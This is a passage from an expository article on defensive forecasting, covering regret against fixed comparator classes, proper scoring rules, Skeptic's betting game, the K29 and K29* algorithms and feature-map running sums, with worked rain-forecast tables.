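# Defensive forecasting: probability forecasts with bounded regret against a fixed comparator class

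## The forecasting game and regret

Defensive forecasting is a method for issuing probability forecasts one at a time, such as the chance of rain each morning. For any sequence of outcomes, the forecaster's total loss is not much larger than that of the best rule in a class chosen beforehand. The total loss can still be large if every rule in the class forecasts poorly.

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005) named the method and gave its first form in *Defensive Forecasting*, a conference paper whose main theorem is about a game between a forecaster and a gambler who bets on the forecaster's errors. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) traced the central result to Leonid Levin's 1976 work on tests of randomness and credited Kakade and Foster, among others, with rediscovering it.

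### The game

The game runs for $T$ rounds; $T$ is the *horizon*. Each round $t$ goes as follows.

1. The forecaster sees the *context* $x_t$, a list of numbers such as this morning's cloud cover and air pressure. Read as a vector, it has length at most $B$.
2. The forecaster announces a probability $p_t$ between 0 and 1 for the event $y_t = 1$, say "it rains today".
3. The outcome $y_t$ becomes known: 1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not.
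4. The forecaster pays a loss that depends on $p_t$ and $y_t$.

These rules don't specify how the outcomes are generated. Defensive forecasting doesn't add the kind of assumption a statistician usually would, such as that the days are independent draws from one distribution. Vovk and colleagues call the other player Reality and assume nothing about its behaviour. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) keeps the same rules and lets the outcomes depend on the forecaster's earlier announcements. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025), a tutorial on the method, allows the hardest case, in which an opponent picks $y_t$ after seeing $p_t$.

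The game allows such an opponent, though it would be an absurd model of weather, because a bound that holds against the worst opponent also holds for every milder source of outcomes. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) points out that the "adversary" in this literature need not be malicious and may simply be a probability distribution. Letting the opponent move second makes a difference only when the forecaster randomises. If the forecaster's method involves no randomness, anyone who knows the method, the past and today's context can work out $p_t$ before the forecaster announces it.

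### Brier score, log loss and properness

Two losses matter most for probability forecasts. The *Brier score* is the squared error $(y_t - p_t)^2$, which is the square of the *residual* $r_t = y_t - p_t$. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Weather services usually quote the average over days, while regret bounds are easier to state for the sum. Some definitions also add the squared error on the probability of "no rain", which doubles the score for a yes-or-no event, as *RCProb* (2026) notes. All scores below use the single-probability form.

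The *log loss* is $-\ln p_t$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1 - p_t)$ if it does not. It differs greatly from the Brier score when a forecast near 0 or 1 is wrong. If it rains after a forecast of 0.01, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. With a forecast of 0.001, the Brier score would be only 0.02 higher, but the log loss would be 2.3 higher. A wrong forecast of exactly 0 or 1 has a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log loss, as *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes for binary forecasts.

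Both losses are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster who knows the true probability has the smallest expected loss by announcing it. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. Let the event have true probability $\theta$ and let the forecaster announce $p$. The expected loss is

$$\theta(1-p)^2 + (1-\theta)p^2 = \theta(1-\theta) + (p-\theta)^2.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $p$, and the second is zero only at $p = \theta$. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, the expected loss is 0.21 for the honest forecast of 0.3, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.30 for a forecast of 0. Expected log loss splits similarly into the entropy of the event (a measure of how uncertain it is) and a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only at $p = \theta$. Both losses are *strictly* proper because the true probability is the only minimiser of the expected loss.

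Many reasonable-looking losses fail this test. In *Competitive on-line learning with a convex loss function*, Vovk analyses the absolute loss $|y_t - p_t|$, whose expected value is $\theta + (1 - 2\theta)p$. This is linear in $p$, so it has a minimum at 0 or 1. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30 per cent therefore minimises expected loss by announcing 0.

In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Glenn Brier, in 1950, with the wish for a score that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly. They credit the first clear statement of properness to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. They also warn that proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The choice of loss can therefore affect which forecaster is judged better.

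Properness still matters when the sequence is adversarial and no $\theta$ generates the outcomes. The regret proof treats the announced $p_t$ as though it were the true probability, and it relies on $p_t$ being the best forecast in that case.

### Comparators and regret

In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi observe that without assumptions about the sequence there is no obvious baseline for judging a forecaster's total loss, so they introduce a set of reference forecasters. Here these are called *comparators*. A comparator is a rule $q$ that turns a context into a forecast, $q_t = q(x_t)$, and is scored with the same loss function on the same outcomes as the forecaster. The *comparator class* $\mathcal{Q}$ is a set of such rules, fixed before the first round.

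*Regret* is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best rule in the class:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (y_t - p_t)^2 \;-\; \min_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (y_t - q(x_t))^2 .$$

The formula uses the Brier score, but any other loss can replace it. The comparator class is fixed before the game starts, and the minimum over it is taken after all the outcomes are known. No one needs to know during the game which member will be best.

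Five days of rain forecasts illustrate how to calculate regret. The context $x$ is the share of the sky that clouds cover at dawn. One comparator ignores $x$ and forecasts a 0.4 probability of rain every day. The other is linear and uses the cloud cover itself as its forecast, $q(x) = x$.

| Day | Cloud cover $x_t$ | Forecast $p_t$ | Rain $y_t$ | Forecaster's loss | Loss of constant 0.4 | Loss of $q(x)=x$ |
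|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Total | | | | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.26 |

It rained on two of the five days, and under the Brier score the best constant is always the average outcome, here 0.4. Against the class of all constants, the forecaster's regret is 1.47 − 1.20 = 0.27. Against the class that holds just the two rules in the table, it is 1.21, because the linear rule is the best member. If the class contained every straight line in $x$, the best member would be roughly $q(x) = -0.30 + 1.46x$, with a loss of 0.12, and the regret would be 1.35. (That line gives a "probability" of −0.15 on day 4. The Brier score can still grade it, and many theorems let linear comparators take values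 outside the interval.) The forecasts are the same in all three cases, but low regret is harder to achieve against a richer class. Perdomo and Recht write that forecasts with low regret "are only as good as the baseline".

Meteorologists have long compared forecasters with *climatology*, a constant forecast equal to the long-run frequency of the event. Their Brier skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's average Brier score to that of climatology. It is negative when the forecaster does worse than climatology, which is also when regret against that constant is positive. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026), for example, uses this score to evaluate its forecasts. On the five days above, with 0.4 as the climatological frequency, the forecaster's skill score is about −0.23.

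### What "fixed" means

A fixed comparator uses the same function from contexts to forecasts every day, but its forecasts may change with the context. Those of $q(x) = x$, for example, ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 within a week. A comparator that used the cloud cover until day 3 and ignored it afterwards would combine two rules, and it belongs to the class only if the combined rule was included from the start.

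The forecasts a fixed rule can make therefore depend on what the context contains. Vovk mentions that in time-series problems the context may hold the most recent outcomes, or all of them. If $x_t$ includes yesterday's weather, then "0.7 after a wet day, 0.2 after a dry one" is a single fixed rule. A rule with a different forecast for every month is also fixed if $x_t$ includes the date.

Regret is no longer a useful measure if the comparator may change freely from round to round. *Weighted Last-Step Min-Max Algorithm with Improved Sub-Logarithmic Regret* (2013) gives a short argument for linear rules, which forecast the inner product of a weight vector with $x_t$. If the weights in each round are $x_t\, y_t / \lVert x_t \rVert^2$, the forecast is exactly $y_t$. This comparator has zero loss in every round, and any algorithm can suffer regret proportional to $T$ against it. Orabona's textbook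 *Online Learning* (2019) separately treats comparators that may change by a limited amount. Defensive forecasting in its basic form competes with a single rule for all rounds.

### Regret that grows more slowly than T

Regret normally rises with the number of rounds $T$, so the usual goal is *sublinear* regret, meaning that the regret divided by $T$ tends to zero, or stays below zero, as $T$ grows. If the regret is $\sqrt{T}$, it is 10 after 100 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. By then the forecaster's average loss is only 0.01 higher than that of the best comparator. A regret of $T/20$, by contrast, stays at 0.05 per round however large $T$ is.

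Regret can also be negative. If the first half of a season is dry and the second half wet, the best constant forecast is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 a day, while a forecaster who notices the change within a few days has a much smaller loss.

A forecaster can achieve sublinear regret even against an opponent who moves second. For the Brier score and the class of all constants, Orabona proves that a forecaster can keep the regret below $4 + 4\ln T$ on every sequence, or about 32 after 1,000 rounds. Orabona traces the idea of regret, which is older than online learning, to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. Savage disliked the word, which he found "charged with emotion". The name seems to have come from John Milnor, and James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games in 1957.

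### Why perfect foresight is the wrong yardstick

A stricter comparison is with somebody who knows every outcome in advance. That person announces 1 on wet days and 0 on dry ones and has zero loss, so regret against perfect foresight equals the forecaster's total loss. No method can keep this loss small on all sequences. For example, if a fair coin determines each outcome, then $\theta = 1/2$ and the formula for expected Brier loss gives at least 1/4 per round whatever the forecaster announces.

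An opponent can make the same loss certain by waiting for the forecast, then setting $y_t = 1$ if $p_t < 0.5$ and $y_t = 0$ otherwise. This construction is Philip Dawid's, and Vovk and colleagues discuss it in connection with calibration (the match between announced probabilities and observed frequencies). The Brier loss is $(1-p_t)^2 > 1/4$ in the first case and $p_t^2 \ge 1/4$ in the second, so it totals at least $T/4$ over $T$ rounds. The log loss totals at least $T \ln 2$, about 0.69 per round.

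The next table runs three forecasters against this opponent for 100 rounds each.

| Forecasts | Outcomes | Forecaster's total loss | Loss with perfect foresight | Loss of best constant | Regret against constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every time | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.5, 0.49, 0.5, 0.49, … | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 25.5 | 0 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 100 | 0 | 25 | 75 |

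The first two forecasters look equally good by total loss, and neither could have gone below 25, but they differ in regret against constants. The first forecaster predicted 0.5 on each of a hundred dry days, which a constant forecast of 0 would have got exactly right. The second came within half a point of 25, the lowest loss any constant could achieve on its sequence. The opponent can force a high loss, but the comparators may also do badly on the sequence that results.

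The first row also shows an oddity in the definition of regret, which uses the comparator's loss on the outcomes that occurred, even if the opponent would have chosen different outcomes against the comparator's forecasts. The constant 0 has zero loss here because the opponent chose no rain every day in response to forecasts of 0.5. If the forecaster had announced 0 every day, this opponent would have chosen rain every day, for a total loss of 100.

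Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object to the standard definition on these grounds and propose *policy regret*, which counts the losses the comparator would have incurred if the player had actually followed it. But they show that when the player sees only the loss of the chosen action, no strategy can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive opponent. Their proof uses an opponent that responds to one particular opening move by imposing the maximum loss in every later round. Sublinear policy regret is possible if the opponent's memory is bounded.

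Defensive forecasting keeps the standard definition of regret. To interpret regret, Vovk requires the forecaster to be "small", meaning that the announcements do not affect later outcomes. The theorem does not need this condition. A rain forecast meets it, but a published forecast that a bank will fail may not. In that case, low regret still correctly describes the realised sequence, but it no longer shows how a different rule would have performed in use.

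## How each forecast is chosen

Defensive forecasting grew out of game-theoretic probability, which builds probability theory on betting games instead of measure theory. Richard von Mises and Jean Ville developed this approach in the first half of the twentieth century, and Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk revived it in a 2001 book. As Shafer (2007) explains in *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting*, the approach proves a classical theorem by constructing a betting strategy that makes a player rich, without risking bankruptcy, if the theorem's prediction fails.

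### Skeptic

Vovk and colleagues call the gambler Skeptic, who treats each forecast as a price. After a forecast of $p_t$, Skeptic can buy tickets at $p_t$ each, and a ticket pays 1 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. The number of tickets $s_t$ may be a fraction, or negative if Skeptic sells. Skeptic's capital $K_t$ then changes as follows:

$$K_t = K_{t-1} + s_t\,(y_t - p_t).$$

Skeptic starts with $K_0 = 1$ and may never place a bet that could push the capital below zero.

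Suppose the forecaster announces 0.5 every day and it rains every day. A Skeptic who starts with capital 1 and buys $K/2$ tickets each morning, where $K$ is the current capital, gains a quarter of that capital each day and has about 87 after 20 days. This is strong evidence against the forecasts, because if rain really came with the announced probabilities, the chance of Skeptic's capital ever reaching $C$ would be at most $1/C$, by an inequality of Joseph Doob. Ville proved a converse. For any event that has probability below $\epsilon$ under the forecasts, Skeptic has a strategy that ends with more than $1/\epsilon$ whenever the event happens. A betting strategy can therefore replace any ordinary statistical test of the forecasts.

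### The theorem of 2005

In the game so far, Skeptic sees the price before choosing how many tickets to buy. Vovk and colleagues reverse this order. Each round, Skeptic first announces a function $S_t$ that gives the number of tickets $S_t(p)$ Skeptic will buy at each possible price $p$. The forecaster looks at $S_t$ and then sets $p_t$. Vovk and colleagues prove that if every $S_t$ is continuous in $p$, the forecaster can ensure $K_0 \ge K_1 \ge K_2 \ge \dots$ whatever the outcomes, so Skeptic never gains money.

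The forecaster is like a shopkeeper who knows in advance how much a customer would buy or sell at each price. If the customer would buy at every price, the shopkeeper charges 1, and no ticket can then make a profit. If the customer would sell at every price, the shopkeeper pays 0. Otherwise, there is a price at which the customer would neither buy nor sell, and the shopkeeper chooses it.

For the proof, note that Skeptic's capital changes by $(y_t - p_t)\,S_t(p_t)$ in round $t$. The forecaster therefore needs a $p_t$ for which

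$$(y - p_t)\,S_t(p_t) \le 0 \quad\text{for both } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

This is the *defensive condition*. Three steps always lead to such a forecast. They are the version that Perdomo and Recht call anticorrelation search.

1. If $S_t(1) \ge 0$, forecast 1.
2. Otherwise, if $S_t(0) \le 0$, forecast 0.
3. Otherwise, find a root of $S_t$, a point $p$ with $S_t(p) = 0$, and forecast that.

In step 3, $S_t$ is continuous, positive at 0 and negative at 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it has a root between 0 and 1. We still need to check Skeptic's gain in each case.

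| Case | Forecast | Skeptic's gain if it rains | Skeptic's gain if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_t(1) \ge 0$ | 1 | $(1-1)\,S_t(1) = 0$ | $(0-1)\,S_t(1) \le 0$ |
| $S_t(1) < 0$ and $S_t(0) \le 0$ | 0 | $(1-0)\,S_t(0) \le 0$ | $(0-0)\,S_t(0) = 0$ |
| $S_t(1) < 0 < S_t(0)$ | a root | 0 | 0 |

That completes the proof, which Vovk and colleagues themselves describe as "very simple".

More than one forecast can satisfy the defensive condition. A forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies it only if it is a root of $S_t$, because the factor $y - p$ is positive for one outcome and negative for the other. A forecast of 1 satisfies it whenever $S_t(1) \ge 0$, and a forecast of 0 whenever $S_t(0) \le 0$. If $S_t(p) = p - 0.4$, then 0, 0.4 and 1 all satisfy the condition. The rule in the 2005 paper looks for a root first and would forecast 0.4, while the three steps above give 1. Both rules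 have the same guarantee, but their Brier scores for a single forecast can be quite different.

The theorem needs $S_t$ to be continuous. Suppose Skeptic buys one ticket at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any price from 0.5 upwards. Then $S_t$ jumps from 1 to −1 and has no root. Whatever the forecaster announces, one of the two outcomes earns Skeptic at least half a unit, and Dawid's opponent from the previous section always picks that outcome. Tests with such jumps need randomised forecasts, which a later section covers. Requiring continuous bets probably excludes little of classical probability theory. The strategies in Shafer and Vovk's book are continuous, and Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural result of the classical theory corresponds to a continuous strategy.

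The theorem turns a law of probability into a forecasting method whenever some continuous strategy makes Skeptic rich if the law fails. A forecaster who plays defensively against that strategy keeps Skeptic from getting rich, so the law holds for the forecasts and outcomes of the game, even against an opponent. The method is called defensive forecasting because the forecaster defends against Skeptic, as Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues explain in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*.

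### Finding the root by bisection

Step 3 starts with the interval from 0 to 1, where $S_t$ is positive at the left end and negative at the right. The forecaster evaluates $S_t$ at the midpoint. If the value is positive, a root lies in the right half, and if it is negative, a root lies in the left half. The forecaster then repeats the test on that half, halving the interval each time. With $S_t(p) = 1 - 2p^2$, whose root is about 0.707, the first four halvings give [0.5, 1], [0.5, 0.75], [0.625, 0.75] and [0.6875, 0.75].

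In their experiments, Vovk and colleagues halved the interval ten times and announced the midpoint of the remaining interval, which has width 1/1024. They skipped the checks at 0 and 1. If $S_t$ is positive everywhere, bisection keeps moving right and ends at about 0.9995, which is close enough to 1 for most purposes.

Bisection usually stops at an approximate root. If $|S_t(p_t)| \le \epsilon$, Skeptic can win at most $\epsilon$ in that round, because $y_t$ and $p_t$ differ by at most 1. The effect over many rounds depends on which bets Skeptic makes.

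### Betting on the forecaster's own past errors

So far $S_t$ could be any continuous function. For the regret bounds, the forecaster invents a particular Skeptic who bets that past errors will continue. The *feature map* $\Phi(x, p)$ is a list of numbers computed from the context and the forecast, and the next section discusses how to choose it. After $t$ rounds the forecaster's record of errors is the *running sum*

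$$V_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s\,\Phi(x_s, p_s), \qquad V_0 = 0,$$

where $r_s$ is the residual of round $s$. The *error function* for the next forecast is the inner product

$$S_t(p) = \langle \Phi(x_t, p),\, V_{t-1} \rangle .$$

If the outcome has exceeded the forecast in past rounds with similar features, $S_t(p)$ is positive and Skeptic buys, and if it has fallen short, Skeptic sells. $S_t(p)$ is continuous in $p$ whenever $\Phi$ is, so the three steps apply.

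The defensive condition then keeps the running sum short. The claim is that for every $T$

$$\lVert V_T \rVert^2 \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^2\,\lVert \Phi(x_t, p_t) \rVert^2 .$$

The proof is by induction on $T$. For $T = 0$ both sides are zero. Suppose the inequality holds after $T-1$ rounds. Since $V_T = V_{T-1} + r_T\,\Phi(x_T, p_T)$, expanding the square gives

$$\lVert V_T \rVert^2 = \lVert V_{T-1} \rVert^2 + 2\,r_T\,S_T(p_T) + r_T^2\,\lVert \Phi(x_T, p_T) \rVert^2 .$$

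The cross term in the middle has the same sign as $(y_T - p_T)\,S_T(p_T)$, which the defensive condition makes zero or negative for either outcome, so dropping it cannot decrease the right-hand side. By the induction hypothesis, $\lVert V_{T-1} \rVert^2$ is at most the sum of the first $T-1$ squared lengths, and adding the last squared length gives the claim.

The running sum is like the position of a walker who starts at the origin and takes one step each round. The defensive condition ensures that no step has a component pointing away from the origin, so by Pythagoras the squared distance from the origin grows by at most the squared length of the step. After 100 steps of length 1, the walker is therefore at most 10 from the origin, compared with 100 if every step went in the same direction.

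If the feature vectors have length at most $M$, each term on the right is at most $M^2$, because a residual never exceeds 1 in size. So $\lVert V_T \rVert \le M\sqrt{T}$, and the average of $r_t\,\Phi(x_t, p_t)$ has length at most $M/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

The same calculation works for approximate roots. If $|S_t(p_t)| \le \epsilon$ in every round, each cross term is at most $2\epsilon$, so the bound on the squared length becomes $M^2T + 2\epsilon T$. With $M = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound on $\lVert V_T \rVert$ is about one per cent higher. Perdomo and Recht use a stricter tolerance that shrinks like an inverse power of $t$. With $\epsilon = 1/t^2$ in round $t$, for example, the approximation adds at most 3.3 to the bound on the squared length over the whole game.

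The number of halvings grows slowly with $t$. The slope of $S_t$ is at most the length of the running sum, which is of order $\sqrt{t}$, times the rate at which $\Phi$ changes with $p$. If both that rate and $M$ are 1, then in round 10,000 the slope is at most about 100, and 14 halvings are enough for a tolerance of 0.01. Each halving requires computing one inner product between $\Phi(x_t, p)$ and the stored running sum.

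### Kolmogorov's 1929 argument

The expansion of the square is an old idea. Andrei Kolmogorov used it in 1929 to prove a weak law of large numbers, and Vovk named his forecasting algorithm K29 after that proof. Kolmogorov assumed that chance generates the outcomes and that $p_t$ is the true probability of $y_t = 1$ given the past. The residual $r_t$ then has expected value zero, so every cross term vanishes on average. The expected squared length of the running sum equals the expected sum of the squared lengths, which is at most $M^2T$. It follows that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the average of $r_t\,\Phi(x_t, p_t)$ has length at most $M/\sqrt{\delta T}$. (Kolmogorov's own theorem is the case $\Phi = 1$.)

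A defensive forecaster doesn't need the probability assumption if it can make the cross term zero or negative for each outcome, instead of only zero on average. Its forecasts then satisfy the bound with $\delta = 1$ on every sequence. Under Kolmogorov's assumptions that case is trivial, since it only guarantees a probability of at least 0. Over 10,000 rounds with $M = 1$, the defensive bound is 0.01 on every sequence, while Kolmogorov's argument gives 0.1 with 99 per cent probability.

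Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues also put the argument in betting terms. If Skeptic buys $2S_t(p_t)$ tickets each round, the total gain is exactly

$$\lVert V_T \rVert^2 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^2\,\lVert \Phi(x_t, p_t) \rVert^2 .$$

The induction above is therefore the 2005 theorem applied to this one strategy. The 2005 paper derived the same algorithm in a longer way, using a strategy for the strong law of large numbers and an informal limit argument.

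A small change to the error function halves the bound. Vovk, in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, starts from the identity $r_t^2 = p_t(1 - p_t) + (1 - 2p_t)\,r_t$, which holds because $y_t$ is 0 or 1. Substituting it into the expansion of the square moves part of the last term into the cross term. The new error function is

$$S_t^*(p) = S_t(p) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2p)\,\lVert \Phi(x_t, p) \rVert^2 ,$$

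and the three steps applied to $S_t^*$ give

$$\lVert V_T \rVert^2 \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(1 - p_t)\,\lVert \Phi(x_t, p_t) \rVert^2 \le \frac{M^2T}{4}.$$

The extra term pulls the forecast towards 0.5. Vovk calls this version K29* and proves that no forecaster can guarantee a bound smaller than the sum in the middle. This is because an opponent who sees $p_t$ can choose rain when $S_t^*(p_t) \ge 0$ and no rain otherwise. The new cross term is then never negative, so the squared length grows by at least $p_t(1 - p_t)\,\lVert \Phi(x_t, p_t) \rVert^2$ in every round.

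### Matching the average

In the simplest case, the forecaster only wants the average forecast to match the average outcome. The feature map is the constant 1, so the running sum $V_{t-1}$ is the sum of past residuals. Since $S_t(p) = V_{t-1}$ doesn't depend on $p$, the forecaster announces 1 when the total of past outcomes exceeds the total of past forecasts, and 0 when it falls short. When the two totals are equal, every forecast satisfies the defensive condition and the forecaster needs a tie-breaking rule.

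Suppose the forecaster starts with $p_1 = 0$ and breaks ties towards 0. After the first round the running sum is $y_1$. The next forecast is 1 if this sum is positive and 0 if it is zero, so $p_2 = y_1$, and the running sum becomes $y_1 + (y_2 - y_1) = y_2$. This repeats in every round, so each forecast after the first equals the previous outcome, and the running sum equals the latest outcome. After $T$ rounds, the difference between the average forecast and the average outcome is $y_T/T$, which is at most $1/T$, whereas the general bound gives only $1/\sqrt{T}$.

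The tie-break matters here. Perdomo and Recht also start at 0 and also conclude that the method repeats the last outcome, but their rule forecasts 1 whenever the running sum is *at least* 0, so it forecasts rain after a dry first day. The two tie-breaks give the following results on the five days of the previous section.

| Day | Rain $y_t$ | Forecast, ties to 0 | Running sum | Forecast, ties to 1 | Running sum |
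|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The "at least 0" rule departs from repetition only once, in the round after the first dry day, and the running sum stays between −1 and 1. The $1/T$ bound therefore survives, although the derivation doesn't. (A forecaster who starts at 1 and breaks every tie towards 1 does repeat the last outcome from the second round on. The mismatch comes from starting at 0 and then breaking ties the other way.)

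No method can guarantee much better than $1/T$. The two possible values of the final outcome lead to running sums that differ by 1, so one of them is at least 1/2 in size. K29* achieves this minimum of 1/2 exactly. With $\Phi = 1$, its error function is $V_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2} - p$, so it first forecasts 0.5 and then repeats the previous outcome, which keeps the running sum at 1/2 or −1/2.

These are still poor forecasts. Repeating the last outcome gives a total Brier score of 3 on the five days in the table, against 1.20 for the constant 0.4. If wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, every forecast is wrong, as in the last row of the previous section's table. The average forecast still equals the average outcome, and Vovk and colleagues remark that the forecaster "fulfils his task too well".

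Vovk points out that K29* can do better on this test than the true probabilities. Suppose a fair coin generates the outcomes and the forecaster announces the true probability, 0.5, every time. After 10,000 tosses the sum of the residuals is typically around 50 in size, whereas K29* keeps it at 1/2. Vovk expects the same for richer feature maps. He has little doubt that the true probabilities are more useful, but finds it unclear what they are better at, and calls this the puzzle of the iterated logarithm. For the constant feature map, at least, they have a lower, and so better, Brier score. Announcing 0.5 scores 0.25 per round, while K29*, which repeats the last toss, averages 0.5.

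### From neutral measures to the 2025 tutorial

Leonid Levin had the central idea in 1976, in a setting without rounds. He asked whether an outcome $\omega$, which may be a whole infinite sequence, looks random with respect to a probability distribution $P$. A test of randomness is a non-negative function $t(\omega, P)$ whose expected value is at most 1 when $\omega$ is drawn from $P$, so a large value is evidence against $P$. Levin found that if the test is suitably continuous and the set of outcomes is compact, some $P$ gives $t(\omega, P) \le 1$ for every $\omega$, and so passes the test whatever the outcome. In *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space*, Gács calls a distribution *neutral* if it has this property for a universal test, one that is at least as strong as every other computable test up to a constant factor.

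Levin's paper contains no proofs. Gács supplied one based on Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial result that also yields Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Day and Miller later used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, and Vovk used a minimax theorem in *Predictions as statements and decisions*. For a single yes-or-no outcome, a distribution is just a number between 0 and 1, so the intermediate value theorem is enough. In *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond*, Canel (2026) uses the general result to prove that Gibbs measures, the equilibrium distributions of statistical physics, exist for a large class of lattice models.

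Neutral measures aren't a practical forecasting method, because nobody can compute them. Gács proved that, under his definition, no program can approximate one even from above or from below, even when the outcomes are just the natural numbers plus a point at infinity. Without that added point, the set of outcomes isn't compact and no neutral measure exists. The 2005 theorem avoids the difficulty by requiring the forecaster to defend against only one chosen, computable strategy at a time, and only for the current round.

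Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, who came to the subject from calibration, showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes. Vovk describes their work as completely independent of Levin's. Foster and Vohra used von Mises's idea of gambling, in which the gambler chooses a subsequence of rounds to bet on. In a June 2003 paper, Vovk and Shafer replaced this idea with Ville's betting capital, but their method still required randomisation. In 2004 Sham Kakade and Foster showed that calibration needs no randomisation if the tests are continuous.

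Akimichi Takemura made the decisive observation for betting strategies in June 2004, after a talk by Shafer at the University of Tokyo. According to the Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group's *Working Papers*, a chronological list with dates, *Defensive Forecasting* followed that September, and Vovk and colleagues presented it at a workshop on artificial intelligence and statistics in January 2005. The list also shows how quickly the method spread to other problems:

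- In November 2004 Vovk posted the first version of the paper on K29*.
- In February 2005 came the extension from yes-or-no events to outcomes with several classes and to bounded numbers.
- In May 2005 Vovk used the method to compete with large classes of decision rules under a convex loss, and in November 2005 he did the same for regression.
- In August 2007 he applied it to prediction with expert advice and, in a separate note, derived the randomised version from the continuous one.

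The February 2005 extension to more than two outcomes is less simple than the original. In this setting, $S_t$ gives a vector at each possible forecast, and the forecaster needs a forecast where that vector is zero or points straight out of the set of forecasts. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a forecast exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Bisection finds it quickly for yes-or-no events, but Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues left finding an efficient method for more outcomes as an open problem.

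Perdomo and Recht's 2025 tutorial does not use Skeptic. It starts with matching averages, proves the bound by induction and then generalises by replacing $r_t\,\Phi(x_t, p_t)$ with any vector $F(x_t, p_t, y_t)$ of the context, forecast and outcome. The forecaster picks $p_t$ so that, for every possible $y$, the inner product of $F(x_t, p_t, y)$ with the sum of the earlier vectors is at most zero. The same induction bounds the length of the full sum. When $F$ is a residual times a feature vector that is continuous in the forecast, the three steps always find a suitable $p_t$. For other choices of $F$, Perdomo and Recht point to more advanced tools, such as Blackwell's approachability theorem from the theory of repeated games.

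## The feature map and its running sums

The feature map $\Phi(x, p)$, a list of $d$ numbers, determines which errors a defensive forecaster corrects. The forecaster chooses the map before the first round, and each number must change continuously with the forecast $p$. The numbers may jump as the context $x$ changes, so a feature that equals 1 on Mondays and 0 on other days is allowed.

### Each feature keeps an account

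For the rain forecasts, with cloud cover $x$ as the context, a simple choice is $\Phi(x, p) = (1, p, x)$, which Perdomo and Recht also use. The running sum $V_{t-1}$ then has three entries, each of which summarizes past errors.

- $\sum r_s$ is the plain total of the residuals. It is positive if it has rained more often than the forecasts implied.
- $\sum r_s p_s$ gives more weight to rounds with high forecasts. It is negative if high forecasts have tended to be too high.
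- $\sum r_s x_s$ gives more weight to cloudy mornings. It is positive if the forecasts have been too low on those mornings.

The error function adds up the three balances, each multiplied by today's value of its feature:

$$S_t(p) = \sum_{s<t} r_s \;+\; p \sum_{s<t} r_s p_s \;+\; x_t \sum_{s<t} r_s x_s .$$

The next table applies the three-step search of the previous section to the same five days as before.

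| Day | Cloud cover $x_t$ | $S_t(p)$ | Forecast $p_t$ | Rain $y_t$ | Accounts after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1, −1, −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −1.18 − p | 0 | 1 | 0, −1, 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.28 − p | 0.28 | 0 | −0.28, −1.08, 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.22 − 1.08p | 0 | 0 | −0.28, −1.08, 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.19 − 1.08p | 0.18 | 1 | 0.54, −0.93, 1.25 |

On day 2 the forecast was 0 and it rained under a cloudy sky, which left the running sum for cloud cover at 0.7. On day 3 this sum, multiplied by a cloud cover of 0.4, raised the forecast to 0.28. The forecasts are still poor, with a total Brier score of 2.76 against 1.20 for a constant forecast of 0.4. This is mostly because the first two forecasts were wild guesses.

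If no feature vector is longer than $M$, then $\lVert V_T \rVert \le M\sqrt{T}$. Here all three features lie between 0 and 1, so we can take $M = \sqrt{3}$, and the bound after five rounds is 3.87. The actual length of $V_5$ is 1.65.

### What a short running sum guarantees

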